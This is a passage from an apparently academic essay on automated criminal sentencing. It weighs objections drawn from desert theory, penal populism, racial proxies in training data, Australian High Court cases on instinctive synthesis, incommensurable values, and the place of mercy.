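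One reply is that excess punishment gets worse the more of it one person suffers, so two years too many for one offender is worse than one year too many for each of two. On that view, the algorithm also helps in the second row, because it relieves the people who suffer the largest excess. Ryberg considers this reply and says he knows of nobody who has defended such a view. Thomsen, however, reports that many theories of just sentencing hold that the badness of a deviation grows faster than its size. If those theories are right, the objection is much weaker.

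Another reply is that equal treatment matters in itself. Ryberg answers that nobody knows how to combine ordinal proportionality with absolute proportionality. If equality always came first, a petty thief who deserved two months' probation should get 20 years because another petty thief did. Giving priority to the absolute amount would justify enormous disparity for a tiny improvement in the average. The two could be weighed against each other, but nobody has proposed how much weight each should get.

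These difficulties matter for a full theory of punishment, but they arise when the two values conflict. They do not conflict in the second row of the table, because the total excess stays the same while the inequality falls. Anyone who values equal treatment for its own sake therefore has a reason to prefer the second set of sentences, without having to decide how to weigh the two values against each other.

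The objection is stronger against an algorithm that also moves the average. If judges moved their sentences halfway towards a prediction of 36 months, the total excess over a deserved six months would rise from 156 months to 228. If they moved them halfway towards a prediction of 12 months, it would fall to 108. Both algorithms would halve the gap between the two groups, so a court that checked only for disparity could not tell them apart.

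The courts could instead train the program on the sentences that past offenders should have received. Ryberg doubts that this is practical, because someone would first have to settle the right level of punishment for each crime, and judges would then have to decide many old cases again. The results might also differ so much from existing law that no legislature would accept them. He calls this the dilemma of AI-based sentencing. A program trained on real sentences is workable but may improve nothing, while courts could not use one trained on ideal sentences, even though its guidance would be sound.

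In other fields, developers train programs on human decisions and still hope the programs will do better than humans. Ryberg (2024), in *Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of medical scans, where a program should catch what radiologists miss. By the same standard, if a prejudiced judge would give eight months and an unbiased one six, a good sentencing program should recommend six. But Thomsen points out that a program can learn to forecast rain because the records show whether it rained, while court records do not show whether a sentence was just.

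Even designers who agreed that all current sentences were too harsh could have trouble choosing between two programs. In Ryberg's example, one program gives three offenders 3, 6 and 8 months, another gives them 4, 3 and 9, and all six sentences are too long. The second program imposes one month less in total but gives two of the three offenders longer sentences. Ryberg knows of no retributivist who has explained how to compare such sets of sentences.

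### Penal populism

Thomsen rejects training on past sentences because at best it would reproduce existing injustice more consistently. He proposes that programmers instead write a theory of just sentencing into the machine, and he argues that such a machine could in principle replace the judge's decision. Since philosophers disagree about which theory is right, he suggests weighting each theory's recommended sentence by how likely the theory is to be true. For example, if someone gives a 45% chance to a theory that recommends 30 days in prison, 30% to one that recommends 180 days, and 25% to one that recommends 135, the weighted average is about 101 days.

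The average of 101 days is not the right sentence under any of the theories, just as no judge chose 21.6 months. The weighted median would be 135 days, so a designer who starts from theories also has to choose an error measure. Thomsen offers the average only as a simplified illustration and says a proper version would account for how bad different deviations are under each theory.

Thomsen's main worry is penal populism, the practice of seeking votes by appealing to the public's ill-informed wish for harsher punishment. He believes that it has driven up sentences for decades in some societies, perhaps many, and that judges have used their discretion to soften the effect. A sentencing program written under the same political pressure would probably be at least as harsh as the present law, with no judge to moderate it. He concludes that automated sentencing may be desirable in theory, but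 that we may still have good reason not to try it.

This worry applies more to a theory written into a program than to Chiao's proposal. Past sentences reflect judges' moderation as well as legislators' severity, and judges can keep moderating if the prediction is only advisory. But a government could also skew a learned model by training it only on the harshest years or by choosing the error measure that produced 36 months from the ten cases, and few voters would notice the latter.

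### Proxies for race

Past sentences may also contain prejudice. *Flipping the Script on Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (Meyer, Horowitz and colleagues, 2022) cites a US Sentencing Commission finding that Black men received sentences 19.1% longer, on average, than white men in similar situations. Removing race from the data may not stop a model from learning this disparity. Suppose white men get 20 months for some crime and Black men get 23.8. A model that cannot tell them apart has to predict the same figure for both, and will be somewhat wrong about each. If neighbourhood, schooling and work history together reveal an offender's race, training will push the model to use them as a substitute for race, because predicting 20 for one group and 23.8 for the other reduces its error.

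In *Learning to Discriminate*, Davies and Douglas (2020) examine racial discrimination by programs that predict reoffending. Even if designers withhold race during training, the program may construct a perfect proxy for it, which would make the precaution useless. They argue that, on some accounts of why discrimination is wrong, using such a proxy is as bad as explicit racial profiling. The same reasoning applies to programs that predict sentences.

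Chiao's algorithm would need only the facts that are relevant to sentencing, which leaves less room for a proxy. But those facts can also reflect prejudice. Meyer and colleagues describe research which found that, after a change in the sentencing rules, the recorded weight of drugs fell just above the threshold for harsher treatment in a substantially larger share of federal drug cases, especially for Black and Hispanic defendants. Prosecutors appear to have had some influence over the recorded weight, even though it looks like a neutral fact about the crime.

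Chiao does not claim that the training data would be unbiased, but he argues in a later chapter that the fair comparison is with present judges, not with an ideal that no court has achieved. His 2018 article cites research that judges have the same implicit biases as other people, and a study that found larger racial disparities in the sentences given by federal judges appointed after 2005, when the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory, than in those given by judges appointed earlier. A model trained on many judges' sentences would average out individual peculiarities but preserve any bias that most of the judges share.

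Van Wingerden and Plesničar (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, agree that a change can be worth making if it improves on the status quo, but argue that nobody can recognise an improvement without knowing the ideal it is meant to approach. The two rows of the table above support them, because the same change in sentences was a clear gain for justice on one view of desert and a doubtful gain on the other. Still, people can sometimes recognise an improvement without a complete ideal. Removing the extra 3.8 months from the Black offenders' sentences would be an improvement under almost any theory of desert, whether the crime deserved 20 months or 10.

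### A model of unusually long federal sentences

Meyer and colleagues built a model of sentences to estimate the risk that the courts pose to a defendant, rather than the risk that a defendant poses to society. They used 57,080 federal sentences from 2016 and 2017, set aside a fifth for testing, and built the model in two stages.

One stage predicts the length of a sentence from facts that a judge may properly consider, including the offence, the defendant's criminal history, the range in the sentencing guidelines, and any statutory minimum or maximum. The model estimates the average sentence for each combination of facts and how widely sentences vary around it. It flags an actual sentence as "especially lengthy" if it is longer than an estimated 90% of sentences for the same facts. It flagged about 6% of sentences, fewer than the intended 10%, because it slightly overestimated the variation.

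This stage accounted for 89% of the variation in sentence length in the cases set aside for testing. That is good evidence for Chiao's assumption that the facts of a case predict the sentence. But the guideline range was one of those facts, so the model was partly predicting how closely judges follow an existing formula. Judges with no guidelines might be much less predictable. When the model predicted a very long sentence, it was also sometimes wrong by 100 months.

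The other stage predicts which defendants will get a flagged sentence, using only facts that should not affect the sentence. These include the defendant's race, sex, age, education and citizenship, the judge's race and sex, the party of the president who appointed the judge, and the place and month of sentencing. Given one flagged and one unflagged case, this stage ranks the flagged one as higher risk about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers in the field call that accuracy "good", and COMPAS typically falls in the same range. The 20% of defendants with the highest predicted risk were about four times as likely to get a flagged sentence as the 20% with the lowest.

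Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that this accuracy measure gives equal weight to false alarms and missed cases, which may be inappropriate. A defence lawyer might prefer several false alarms to one client going into court without a warning. The team also had no details of plea bargaining, which resolves most federal cases and can affect the sentence.

The model was intended for defendants and their lawyers. The American Civil Liberties Union, which took part in the work, suggests in *What if Algorithms Worked For Accused People, Instead of Against Them?* that public defenders could use it in plea negotiations and that prisoners could cite it when asking a court to reduce a sentence or the president to grant clemency. But Aaron Horowitz, the organisation's chief data scientist, said in Government Technology's *Criminal Justice Algorithm Predicts Risk of Biased Sentencing* that the model was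 only a prototype and that he was not sure anyone would or should use it. He and his colleagues also hoped it would make people think harder about the assumptions in the risk scores courts already use.

Meyer and colleagues assume in their model that current practice is roughly reasonable, since the model flags only sentences that are long by current standards. They say that a critic could fairly use other countries' sentences as the standard instead. The assumption matters even within one country. The model treats variation around the average as a bell curve, which puts the threshold for a flag about 1.28 standard deviations above the average. In the ten cases where six offenders got 12 months and four got 36, the average is 21.6 months and the standard deviation about 11.8, so the threshold would be about 36.7 months. The model would flag none of the four longer sentences, even though they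 are three times as long as the others.

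## The objection that the weighing cannot be put into numbers

Australian courts forbid most of the arithmetic that Robinson wanted judges to do. Their method is instinctive synthesis, in which a judge considers all the factors together and chooses a sentence without assigning a number to each one. The phrase comes from a 1975 judgment in the state of Victoria. Australia's highest court later endorsed the method in two drug cases, and the judges' reasons also bear on automated sentencing.

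### Two Australian drug cases

The earlier case, the High Court of Australia's *Wong v The Queen* (2001), concerned two men convicted of helping to import more than nine kilograms of heroin. An appeal court in New South Wales had raised their sentences from 12 years to 14 and, in the same judgment, published a table of sentences for couriers and other minor participants, based on the weight of the drug. The range for 3.5 to 10 kilograms was 10 to 15 years, with an "increment" for anyone high in the organisation.

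The High Court allowed the men's appeals. Three of its six judges, Gaudron, Gummow and Hayne, wrote that the weight of the drugs was a poor chief measure of guilt, since many people who help to import them do not know how much they are handling. Their deeper objection was that giving one factor a fixed value while leaving the others unchanged may be quite wrong, because the factors depend on one another. An offender's guilty plea, her remorse, her help to the police and the danger this help puts her in are all connected, so a separate percentage for one of them is artificial. A fact that makes one offence less serious may also make another more serious. They concluded that a numerical guideline would either leave out relevant considerations or become too complicated to apply.

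They also distrusted statistics, because the average of twenty or thirty past sentences means little to a judge who does not know why the highest were so high and the lowest so low. This objection applies to any predictive model that gives a judge only a figure, though the complaint about small samples does not apply to a model trained on tens of thousands of cases.

A majority of the High Court of Australia adopted this view in *Markarian v The Queen* (2005). Markarian, a heroin addict, had driven a dealer around for about five months in return for heroin. He pleaded guilty to taking part in the supply of 415 grams of heroin, and the trial judge sentenced him to two and a half years. The appeal court raised this to eight years, the same sentence as the dealer's, which was short because the dealer had helped the police. Justice Hulme, who wrote the appeal court's reasons, set out the steps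 he used to calculate Markarian's sentence.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Maximum for supplying less than 250 grams | 15 years |
| Cut by about a third, mainly for his lesser role | 10 years |
| Cut by a quarter for the guilty plea | 7.5 years |
| Add 18 months to 2 years for other offences | 9 to 9.5 years |
| Sentence imposed | 8 years |

In the High Court, Justice McHugh could not work out how nine years or more had become eight. All six judges agreed that the sentence could not stand. Four of them explained in joint reasons that Hulme had started from the maximum for a different category of offence and made deductions from it, without asking how Markarian's conduct compared with the worst conduct in that category. He had also assumed that supplying more heroin is always worse, but the four judges answered that someone might supply a small amount in order to addict an infant.

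The four judges said in their joint reasons that courts may not "add and subtract item by item" to reach a prison term. However, a judge may use arithmetic in a simple case with few considerations, and may state how much a guilty plea reduced the sentence. The four judges also said that the reasoning must be accessible to victims, the parties and the public, and that "there is no single correct sentence".

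McHugh went further and rejected "two-tier" sentencing, which he described as fixing a sentence for the offence and then adjusting it for other factors, most of them personal to the offender. He thought the starting figure was itself a value judgement, so the sums that followed added only an appearance of precision. For some crimes he thought a starting figure was meaningless. No judge, for example, could fix one for a mother who had killed her newborn baby without considering her circumstances. He also rejected statistical regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes to a result, because he thought criminal cases varied too much for equations.

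### Justice Kirby and the critics

Justice Kirby agreed that Markarian's sentence was wrong, but he thought Hulme had been right to set out the steps. The High Court could find the mistakes only because Hulme had shown his steps. If the appeal court had said only that it chose eight years by instinct, Markarian would almost certainly have lost. Kirby thought that talk of instinct amounted to a claim to "unexplainable and unreviewable power". In *Wong* he had asked how a judge could think of a discount without having in mind the number to be discounted. Yet he accepted that there is no single correct sentence, and that judges cannot work down from the maximum in mathematical steps. He wanted judges to show their reasoning, and never suggested that a formula could do the reasoning for them.

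The method's main academic critic is Mirko Bagaric, who with Wolf later proposed sentencing by computer. In *Sentencing*, he quotes an appeal court's admission that a sentencing decision is "entirely opaque" about the weight of each factor. He argues that this opacity lets courts disagree without noticing. The Victorian Court of Appeal refused to treat one woman's pregnancy as a reason to reduce her sentence. About a year later, without mentioning that case, it recognised that pregnancy could be a reason for leniency. A drafter who had to enter a number for pregnancy would have had to decide whether it should affect the sentence.

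Bagaric also cites average sentences of 154 months in New South Wales and 66 months in Victoria for trafficking a commercial quantity of ecstasy between 2000 and 2004. But the figures come from only 63 cases across the country, and they do not show whether the offenders in the two states had done similar things.

Bagaric's most direct argument is that Australian judges already use numbers. They commonly take 10 to 30 per cent off a sentence for a guilty plea, and up to half for a plea combined with help to the authorities. He sees no conceptual barrier to treating every other factor the same way. McHugh had already offered a reason to doubt this. The discount for a plea is an incentive that saves the courts time, and it does not measure how much punishment the offender deserves. A court can therefore apply it separately from the rest of the sentence, without considering the details of the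 crime. Remorse is harder to separate, because how much it should reduce the sentence may depend on the crime and on why the offender feels it.

Judges may be less instinctive than the term "instinctive synthesis" suggests. For *Instinctive synthesis*, Tai (2021) interviewed judges from three levels of court in Victoria. Most opposed hard limits on their discretion, but the vast majority found it useful to organise the factors under headings such as the seriousness of the offence and the offender's circumstances. Tai found this informal process broadly similar to the steps in English sentencing guidelines, which many judges in Victoria strongly oppose.

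### What the objection hits

The High Court's complaint about adding and subtracting is sound. Suppose a court starts at 60 months for the getaway driver and allows 25 per cent for her plea and 20 per cent for her remorse. If it adds the percentages, it takes off 45 per cent and the sentence is 33 months. If it applies them in turn, 60 becomes 45 and then 36. Someone has to choose between the two methods, and the facts of the robbery don't help. If the court mixes percentages with fixed amounts, the order also matters. Hulme took a quarter off ten years and then added at least 18 months, which makes nine years. If he had added the 18 months first, he would have reached about eight years and seven months.

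Chiao pointed out that fixed weights also fail when the same fact can support a lighter sentence in one case and a harsher one in another. A good reputation usually helps an offender, but it may count against a man who used it to win the trust of people he then defrauded.

| | Crime did not depend on trust | Crime depended on trust |
|---|---|---|
| No particular reputation | 24 months | 28 months |
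| Good reputation | 18 months | 32 months |

A good reputation takes off six months in one column and adds four in the other, so no single weight for reputation can produce both columns. A formula can if it includes a term for the combination of reputation and trust. The sentence in months is 24 − 6G + 4T + 10GT, where G is 1 if the offender had a good reputation and 0 otherwise, and T is 1 if the crime depended on trust and 0 otherwise. The last term applies only when both facts are present, and it reverses the effect of a good reputation.

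The objection therefore rules out a list of fixed additions and subtractions, but not an objective function. V(s, c) takes in the whole case at once and need not contain a starting point, a discount or a separate weight for any factor. This resembles McHugh's own description of instinctive synthesis, in which the judge identifies all the factors and settles on a sentence only at the end. The judges in *Wong* also said that equal justice requires the same outcome in relevantly identical cases. A function meets this requirement because the same input always gives the same output.

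McHugh supported his view with psychology. People tend to give too much weight to one or two familiar factors, and he thought a starting figure made this worse. But he conceded that instinctive synthesis, in which the judge weighs everything at once, is open to the same criticism. This human bias is one of the better arguments for letting a machine do the weighing.

### Particularism and judgement that no code can capture

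Chiao used particularism against fixed weights, and a stronger version of it might also defeat a function with combined terms. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), the particularist Jonathan Dancy argues that a fact can change from a reason for something into a reason against it, and can also strengthen, weaken or switch off other reasons without being a reason itself. The term 10GT in the formula above does something similar, since the victims' trust turns a point in the offender's favour into a point against him. Dancy concludes that moral thinking does not depend on a supply of general principles. V could still exist if he is right, since a function need not correspond to any principle.

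John McDowell's argument is more troublesome for a designer. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), he holds that however carefully someone writes a code of conduct, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically would strike a good person as wrong. Suppose a program contains every fact its designers could think of and every combination of them. Then a getaway driver comes to court who turned back halfway through the escape to help the shop assistant, who had collapsed. If the program has no entry for this, it will sentence her as though she had kept driving. The designers can add an entry, but McDowell expects more such cases to follow.

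*Correcting the Manifest Error That Is the Approach to Manifest Error* (Anderson, Bagaric and Murphy, 2023) cites two studies that tried to count the factors courts consider. One found 229 and the other 292. If each of 229 factors is either present or absent, they can combine in about 10<sup>69</sup> ways. No drafter could assign a sentence to each combination, and no court's records could contain more than a tiny fraction of them. A workable function therefore has to assume that most combinations make no special difference to the sentence.

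Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith gave a reason for optimism in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). People learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, often in agreement with one another. That would be hard to explain if the cases had nothing in common. McDowell could reply that the cases do have something in common, but that only someone who already shares the relevant moral concerns can see it. A novice judge, for example, learns to recognise cruelty without being given a definition in neutral terms.

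McDowell's argument is strongest against a program that reads a fixed form, because the form has no box for the driver's return to the shop. A program that reads the full record in ordinary language at least receives that fact. Philosophy cannot settle in advance whether the program will then respond as a good judge would, because that is a question about its performance. But McDowell does show that a program's good performance on familiar cases is weak evidence of how it will handle unusual ones.

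### Prison or community service

Particularism concerns how facts combine. A different objection is that the values themselves are incommensurable, meaning that they share no common scale for measuring one against another. In a 2013 case that Bagaric quotes, the High Court referred to the judge's duty to balance "often incommensurable factors".

Values can sometimes be compared without a common scale. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that a very good example of one value can plainly be better than a very poor example of another. A judge would not need units to see that sparing a small child a year without her mother is better than preserving a barely noticeable amount of deserved punishment. To show that V does not exist, a critic has to find two sentences that cannot be ranked at all, and philosophers use the small-improvement argument for this.

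Suppose the judge is choosing between six months in prison and 300 hours of community service for the driver. Prison better reflects the seriousness of the robbery, and community service is better for the child. After full consideration, the judge finds neither sentence better than the other. The two might be exactly equal. Now suppose the probation service offers 300 hours of equally hard work at a site nearer the child's nursery, which is slightly better than the original community service and worse in no respect. If the original was exactly as good as prison, the improved version must be better than prison. But the judge may well find that it is not, because the shorter journey matters too little to settle the choice between prison and community service.

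Prison and the original community service were therefore not equal, and neither was better. No pair of numbers can represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is greater. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treats this pattern as the mark of incommensurability. Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), thinks such options can still be compared, because there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". On either view, a single function V misdescribes the choice.

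The simplest reply is that one sentence may be better by a margin too small for the judge to notice, as one of two similar bags may be heavier without feeling heavier. This is hard to rule out. But bags can be put on a scale, and nobody has described what kind of further fact about the robbery or the child would settle the judge's question. Another reply, which John Broome has defended, is that "better" is vague. There may be no truth about exactly when community service becomes better than prison, just as there is none about exactly when a man becomes bald. On this view too, whoever writes V must draw a line that the values don't determine.

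A legislature could set the exchange rate itself, by declaring that 300 hours of community service equal six months in prison. Robinson's sanction units required rates of this kind. The small-improvement argument does not rule this out, and the machine could then use the rate to calculate sentences. But the rate would be the legislature's decision, and the machine's use of it would not show that the decision was right.

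### When a ranking can be given numbers

Numbers can represent a ranking of finitely many sentences exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. It is complete if, of any two sentences, one is at least as good as the other. It is transitive if, whenever *a* is at least as good as *b* and *b* is at least as good as *c*, *a* is at least as good as *c*. The designer can then score each sentence by counting the available sentences, including itself, that it is at least as good as. If supervision is better than a year in prison, and a year is better than three, the scores are 3, 2 and 1. This method needs no common scale or weights. The scores record only the order, so they do not mean that supervision is three times as good as three years in prison, and they cannot be compared with the scores in another case.

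With infinitely many options, even a complete and transitive ranking may be impossible to represent with numbers. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the standard example in 1954. It is called a lexicographic ordering because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Suppose desert always comes first and mercy only breaks ties. Let the desert score be any point on the line from 0 to 1, and let each score have two possible sentences, one harsher and one more merciful. To represent this ranking, V must give the more merciful sentence a higher number, which leaves a gap between the two. Because desert comes first, the gaps for different scores cannot overlap, so each contains a fraction that no other gap contains. But a line has more points than there are fractions, so V cannot exist.

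In such cases, there must also be a list of options, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, such that whenever one option is better than another, some option on the list ranks between them or level with one of them. The dictionary ordering has no such list.

Courts do not face this problem because they choose from a finite number of sentences. Prison terms from zero to 25 years, in whole months, give 301 options, and adding different kinds of community sentence keeps the total finite. A legislature that wanted to rank sentences by desert and use mercy only to break ties could use V = 100 × desert + mercy, as long as both scores are whole numbers from 0 to 99.

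Transitivity is less of a problem than completeness. Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, argue that "better than" can be circular, but a judge who thought one year better than two, two better than three and three better than one would have no best sentence to pass. The main dispute is therefore about completeness, the target of the small-improvement argument. That argument still applies when the only options are prison terms. If desert supports 24 months and mercy supports 12, those two sentences may be as hard to rank as prison and community service.

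The High Court's remark that there is no single correct sentence leaves open whether the weighing can be put into numbers. It could mean that several sentences tie for best, in which case a function would give them the same number. It could also mean that some sentences can't be ranked against each other, even as equals, which a function cannot represent. Appeal courts leave a sentence alone even if they would have chosen a somewhat different one, which is consistent with both readings.

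### A range instead of one sentence

An incomplete ranking can still rule out many options. The designer can represent it with a set of functions instead of one, and count a sentence as better than another only if every function in the set scores it higher. For example, suppose the driver's three possible sentences have the same invented scores as before, and everyone accepts that mercy should count at least as much as the other values and at most twice as much, but nobody can narrow that range further.

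| Weight on mercy | Three years in prison | One year in prison | Two years' supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | **15** | 14 |
| 1⅓ | 14 | **16** | **16** |
| 2 | 14 | 18 | **20** |

One year beats three years at every weight in the range, so the machine can eliminate three years. One year is best when the weight on mercy is below 1⅓, and supervision is best above it. The machine can report both sentences and show that the choice depends on this weight, but it has no basis for choosing between them unless someone decides how much mercy should count.

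This is close to McHugh's account of sentencing. He wrote that there is no objectively correct sentence, only a range that most experienced judges would accept. An Australian appeal court intervenes when a sentence falls outside that range, calling the sentence "manifestly excessive" or "manifestly inadequate". Anderson and colleagues argue that nobody can logically call a sentence too long or too short without a mathematical reference point. They are right that some standard is needed, but an upper and a lower limit are enough, without a single correct figure between them.

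The courts are reluctant to state even the limits. Bagaric describes a 2014 case in which prosecutors had agreed during plea negotiations that the right range for a drug offender named Barbaro was 32 to 37 years. The sentencing judge refused to hear the range and sentenced him to life. The High Court approved, saying that fixing a range wrongly suggests that sentencing is a mathematical exercise. Justice Gageler, a member of the court, observed that prosecutors may still argue on appeal that a sentence fell outside the available range. That argument assumes the range already existed when the judge passed sentence. McHugh himself had used figures in this way in *Markarian*, pointing out that none of 22 offenders sentenced for the same offence over about six years had received more than eight years.

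A range allows unequal treatment, because two drivers with identical cases could receive sentences from opposite ends of it. A machine could prevent this by using the same function from the set in every case. The choice of function would be arbitrary within the limits, but neither driver could complain that the other had a more lenient judge.

### Limits set by desert

The American criminologist Norval Morris made limiting retributivism well known. Because it asks desert only for an upper and a lower limit, it fits easily into an objective function. Let L(c) be the least punishment that the offender in case *c* could deserve, let U(c) be the most, and let P(s, c) score each sentence for the other aims, such as preventing crime. The machine's task becomes:

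choose the sentence s that maximises P(s, c), where L(c) ≤ s ≤ U(c).

Suppose the driver deserves between 6 and 24 months, and P falls steadily as the sentence moves away from the best length for prevention. If that length is 12 months, she gets 12. If it is 36, she gets 24, and if immediate release would be best for prevention, she gets 6. No gain in prevention can raise the sentence above 24 months. A weighted sum has no such limit, because a large enough score for prevention will outweigh any loss of desert. The method also does not require deciding how much prevention makes up for a given loss of desert, so it avoids the comparison that the small-improvement argument makes doubtful. But P still has to combine deterrence, rehabilitation and anything else that counts between the limits, and those values may be incommensurable too.

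Some writers keep only the upper limit, so that other considerations can only reduce the sentence. Khalili Paji, Davoodabadi and Ebrahimi, in *Feasibility of Applying Algorithmic Criminal Justice in the Sentencing phase*, attribute this view to Morris himself and connect it with a proposal that Ryberg made in 2025. Under this proposal, the judge chooses a sentence first. The algorithm then calculates one from past cases, and the judge sees it only if it is lower.

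This partly answers Ryberg's earlier worry that an algorithm might reduce disparity without reducing excessive punishment. In the ten cases split between 12 and 36 months, a prediction of the mean, 21.6 months, would not change the six shorter sentences. If the judges accepted it for the other four, the average would fall to about 15.8 months. But the ceiling in this scheme is the sentence the judge first had in mind, which may not be what the offender deserves. If judges and past sentences are both too harsh, the lower of the judge's sentence and the prediction may still be too high.

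Australian law also uses desert mainly as a ceiling, and its leading example shows how hard the ceiling is to locate. Nettle's *The Jurisprudence of the High Court of Australia on Sentencing* recounts the two appeals of a man named Veen. At 20, with brain damage from alcohol abuse, he stabbed a man to death and was sentenced to life imprisonment to protect the community. In 1979 the High Court held that his dangerousness could not justify more punishment than was proportionate to the crime, and reduced the sentence to 12 years. He was paroled in 1983 and killed another man the same year. He was again sentenced to life, and the High Court upheld the sentence. The judges repeated that a sentence must not exceed what is proportionate, but said that a court may consider the protection of the community when choosing a proportionate sentence.

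Both crimes were manslaughter by a man with diminished responsibility, yet the longest sentence he could deserve had apparently risen from about 12 years to life. The later killing, which had no apparent provocation, may have been worse, and he had killed before. But a program would need a value for U(c) before it took his dangerousness into account, and the two decisions give good reason to suspect that the courts raised the limit because he was dangerous.

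### Proportionality without numbers

*The Logic of Proportionality* (2013), by the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor, deals with constitutional courts and legislators, who must often decide whether a benefit to one right or value justifies the harm to another. Sartor, who works on computer models of legal reasoning, argues that people can soundly compare such benefits and harms without putting figures on them, much as they can see that one pile of sand is bigger than another without counting the grains.

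A court can apply his approach to the driver's sentence. It can start by discarding any sentence that does worse than another on some value and better on none. This rules out the community service far from the nursery, because the nearer placement is better for the child and otherwise the same. The court can then compare gains and losses by rough size. Moving from three years in prison to one gives up a little desert and a little prevention for a moderate gain in mercy, which looks like a good exchange. Moving from one year to supervision gives up a lot of desert for another moderate gain in mercy, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much mercy matters. The court reaches the same result as with the set of functions, without having to claim that desert fell from 7 to 3.

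This kind of reasoning suits a judge who must explain a sentence aloud, and a program can do it too, because it can compare labels such as "small" and "large" as easily as numbers. But incommensurability is still a problem when the court weighs a loss of desert it calls small against a gain in mercy it calls moderate. If desert and mercy share no scale, a moderate amount of one need not outweigh a small amount of the other. If they share a rough scale, and the court's comparisons are complete and transitive, the counting method will turn those judgments into numbers after all. Otherwise the program will reject the three years, return both the year in prison and the supervision, and leave the judge to choose.

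## The objection that mercy cannot be a rule

Mercy had its own column, beside desert and prevention, in the tables that scored the getaway driver's possible sentences. Some philosophers think this column is a mistake, because nothing a designer could put in it would be mercy.

The worry goes back to a theological puzzle. In *Two Puzzles About Mercy*, Markosian (2013) explains that the medieval theologian Anselm could not see how anyone could be just and merciful at once, because justice seemed to require giving people what they deserve, and mercy seemed to mean treating them less harshly than they deserve.

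A later form of the puzzle is about the judge's reasons for leniency. Suppose a judge gives the driver a year less than the usual sentence. If the judge has a good reason, it applies to every offender in the same position, so justice requires the same reduction for all of them and the leniency is part of justice. If the judge has no good reason, the leniency is arbitrary. Either way, mercy is not a separate value.

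The law professor Dan Markel argued against mercy on this basis. According to Hessick (2026), in *Equality and Justice*, Markel argued that if everyone has a right to the same liberties, the state can hardly honour that right by sparing some offenders and not others. He accepted leniency for reasons related to the offender's choice to commit the crime or the crime's severity, but he called this doing justice more exactly rather than mercy.

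A designer could accept the puzzle. If every good reason for leniency belongs to justice and any other leniency is arbitrary, the program needs only a fuller account of what offenders deserve and loses nothing by omitting the rest. To show that a machine would miss something, a critic has to describe a worthwhile kind of leniency that no general reason captures.

### What mercy might add to justice

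The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy doubted that judges should show mercy. Tasioulas (2003), in *Mercy*, quotes his argument that if mercy departs from justice, it must be a vice, "a product of morally dangerous sentimentality". The argument is weaker for private people. A creditor may release a poor debtor because the debt is hers to give up, but a judge has a duty to punish and no claim of her own to waive. Seneca, who wrote *On Mercy* for the emperor Nero, similarly urged him to forgive wrongs done to himself far more readily than wrongs done to others. The driver wronged the shop assistant, so on Murphy's view the judge has nothing to waive, and it would be correct to leave a mercy term out of the program.

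How widely this argument applies depends on the theory of desert. *The Morality of Mercy* points out that anyone who thinks desert is sufficient to justify punishment cannot defend suspending a deserved sentence without contradiction. People who treat desert only as an upper limit avoid the contradiction because they don't require the judge to sentence up to that limit. But they still have to explain why one offender should get less than another.

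Martha Nussbaum's explanation, in *Equity and Mercy* (1993), is that the law takes too little into account. She draws on Seneca's description of mercy as an inclination of the mind towards leniency, and compares the merciful judge to the reader of a novel, who follows a whole life and sees how a person came to do wrong. If the driver had depended since childhood on an older brother who planned the robbery, she might still be fully responsible in law, but a judge who knew her story might want to punish her less.

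*Mercy in Context* illustrates the dispute with a woman convicted of premeditated murder, for which the law requires fifty years in prison. She once won a medal for bravery as a soldier, which has no bearing on her guilt and is not mentioned in the sentencing rules. Markel would ignore the medal, because counting it would treat other murderers unequally and diminish the victim's moral standing. Nussbaum would take it seriously. A programmer could easily give a medal a value of minus two years, so Markel and Nussbaum would still disagree whether a judge or a machine passed sentence. Nussbaum's account is hard to program because it is open-ended, and the next offender's life story may include something relevant that nobody has listed.

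Tasioulas rejects the step in the puzzle from "there is a good reason" to "it belongs to justice". That step treats every moral consideration as a matter of justice, which is the very point in dispute. A reason can apply to every like case and still be a reason of charity. He gives four grounds for mercy:

- a terrible upbringing that made it hard to form a law-abiding character;
- circumstances that made this particular crime unusually hard to resist;
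- a grave misfortune that the full punishment would cruelly worsen;
- sincere repentance and reform.

For the third, Tasioulas imagines a father who illegally failed to fit smoke detectors and lost his whole family in a fire. The father deserves punishment, but Tasioulas thinks punishment is mainly meant to communicate condemnation, and that it would be cruel to condemn him in full when he is already consumed by grief and remorse.

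On this view, a single fact can count twice. When a woman kills a partner who has abused her for years, the abuse first lowers her culpability and so the sentence she deserves. The judge then considers it again as a reason for compassion towards someone facing a deserved punishment. A formula could include both steps, though a drafter who mistook the second for an accidental repetition might delete it.

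Tasioulas holds that mercy responds mainly to the offender's own plight. On his account, leniency meant to protect the driver's child is not mercy, even if it is justified. The driver's distress at losing the child could be a ground for mercy, and so could her remorse.

The legal philosopher Mary Sigler would call much of this equity. Pryor (2016), in *mercy is not justice but equity is*, quotes her view that equity adjusts a general law to the details of a case so that the result is truly just, while mercy gives the offender less than justice demands. She fears that calling every reduction mercy turns a claim of right into a plea for a favour. If the usual penalty for robbery assumes that the offender threatened the victim, the driver can demand a lower one as a matter of equity. In principle, a program can handle equity well, because equity consists of reasons that a better formula would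 already have included.

Menashe (2021) challenges the designer most directly, in *Should We Be Merciful to the Merciless*. He calls the judge's effort to see the case through the defendant's eyes "lesser mercy", and the power to depart from strict retribution "greater mercy". He argues that equity cannot replace mercy, because rational analysis may not be enough to deal with the particulars of a case. A judge who has made every allowance the law provides could therefore still spare the driver prison, though the driver would have no right to insist on it.

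But if analysis finds no difference between her and the next driver, the puzzle's objection that mercy is arbitrary applies again. Menashe's argument needs a real difference that the judge can perceive but nobody can put into words. A written rule could not capture that difference, but a program that learns from what judges do might.

### Writing rules for mercy

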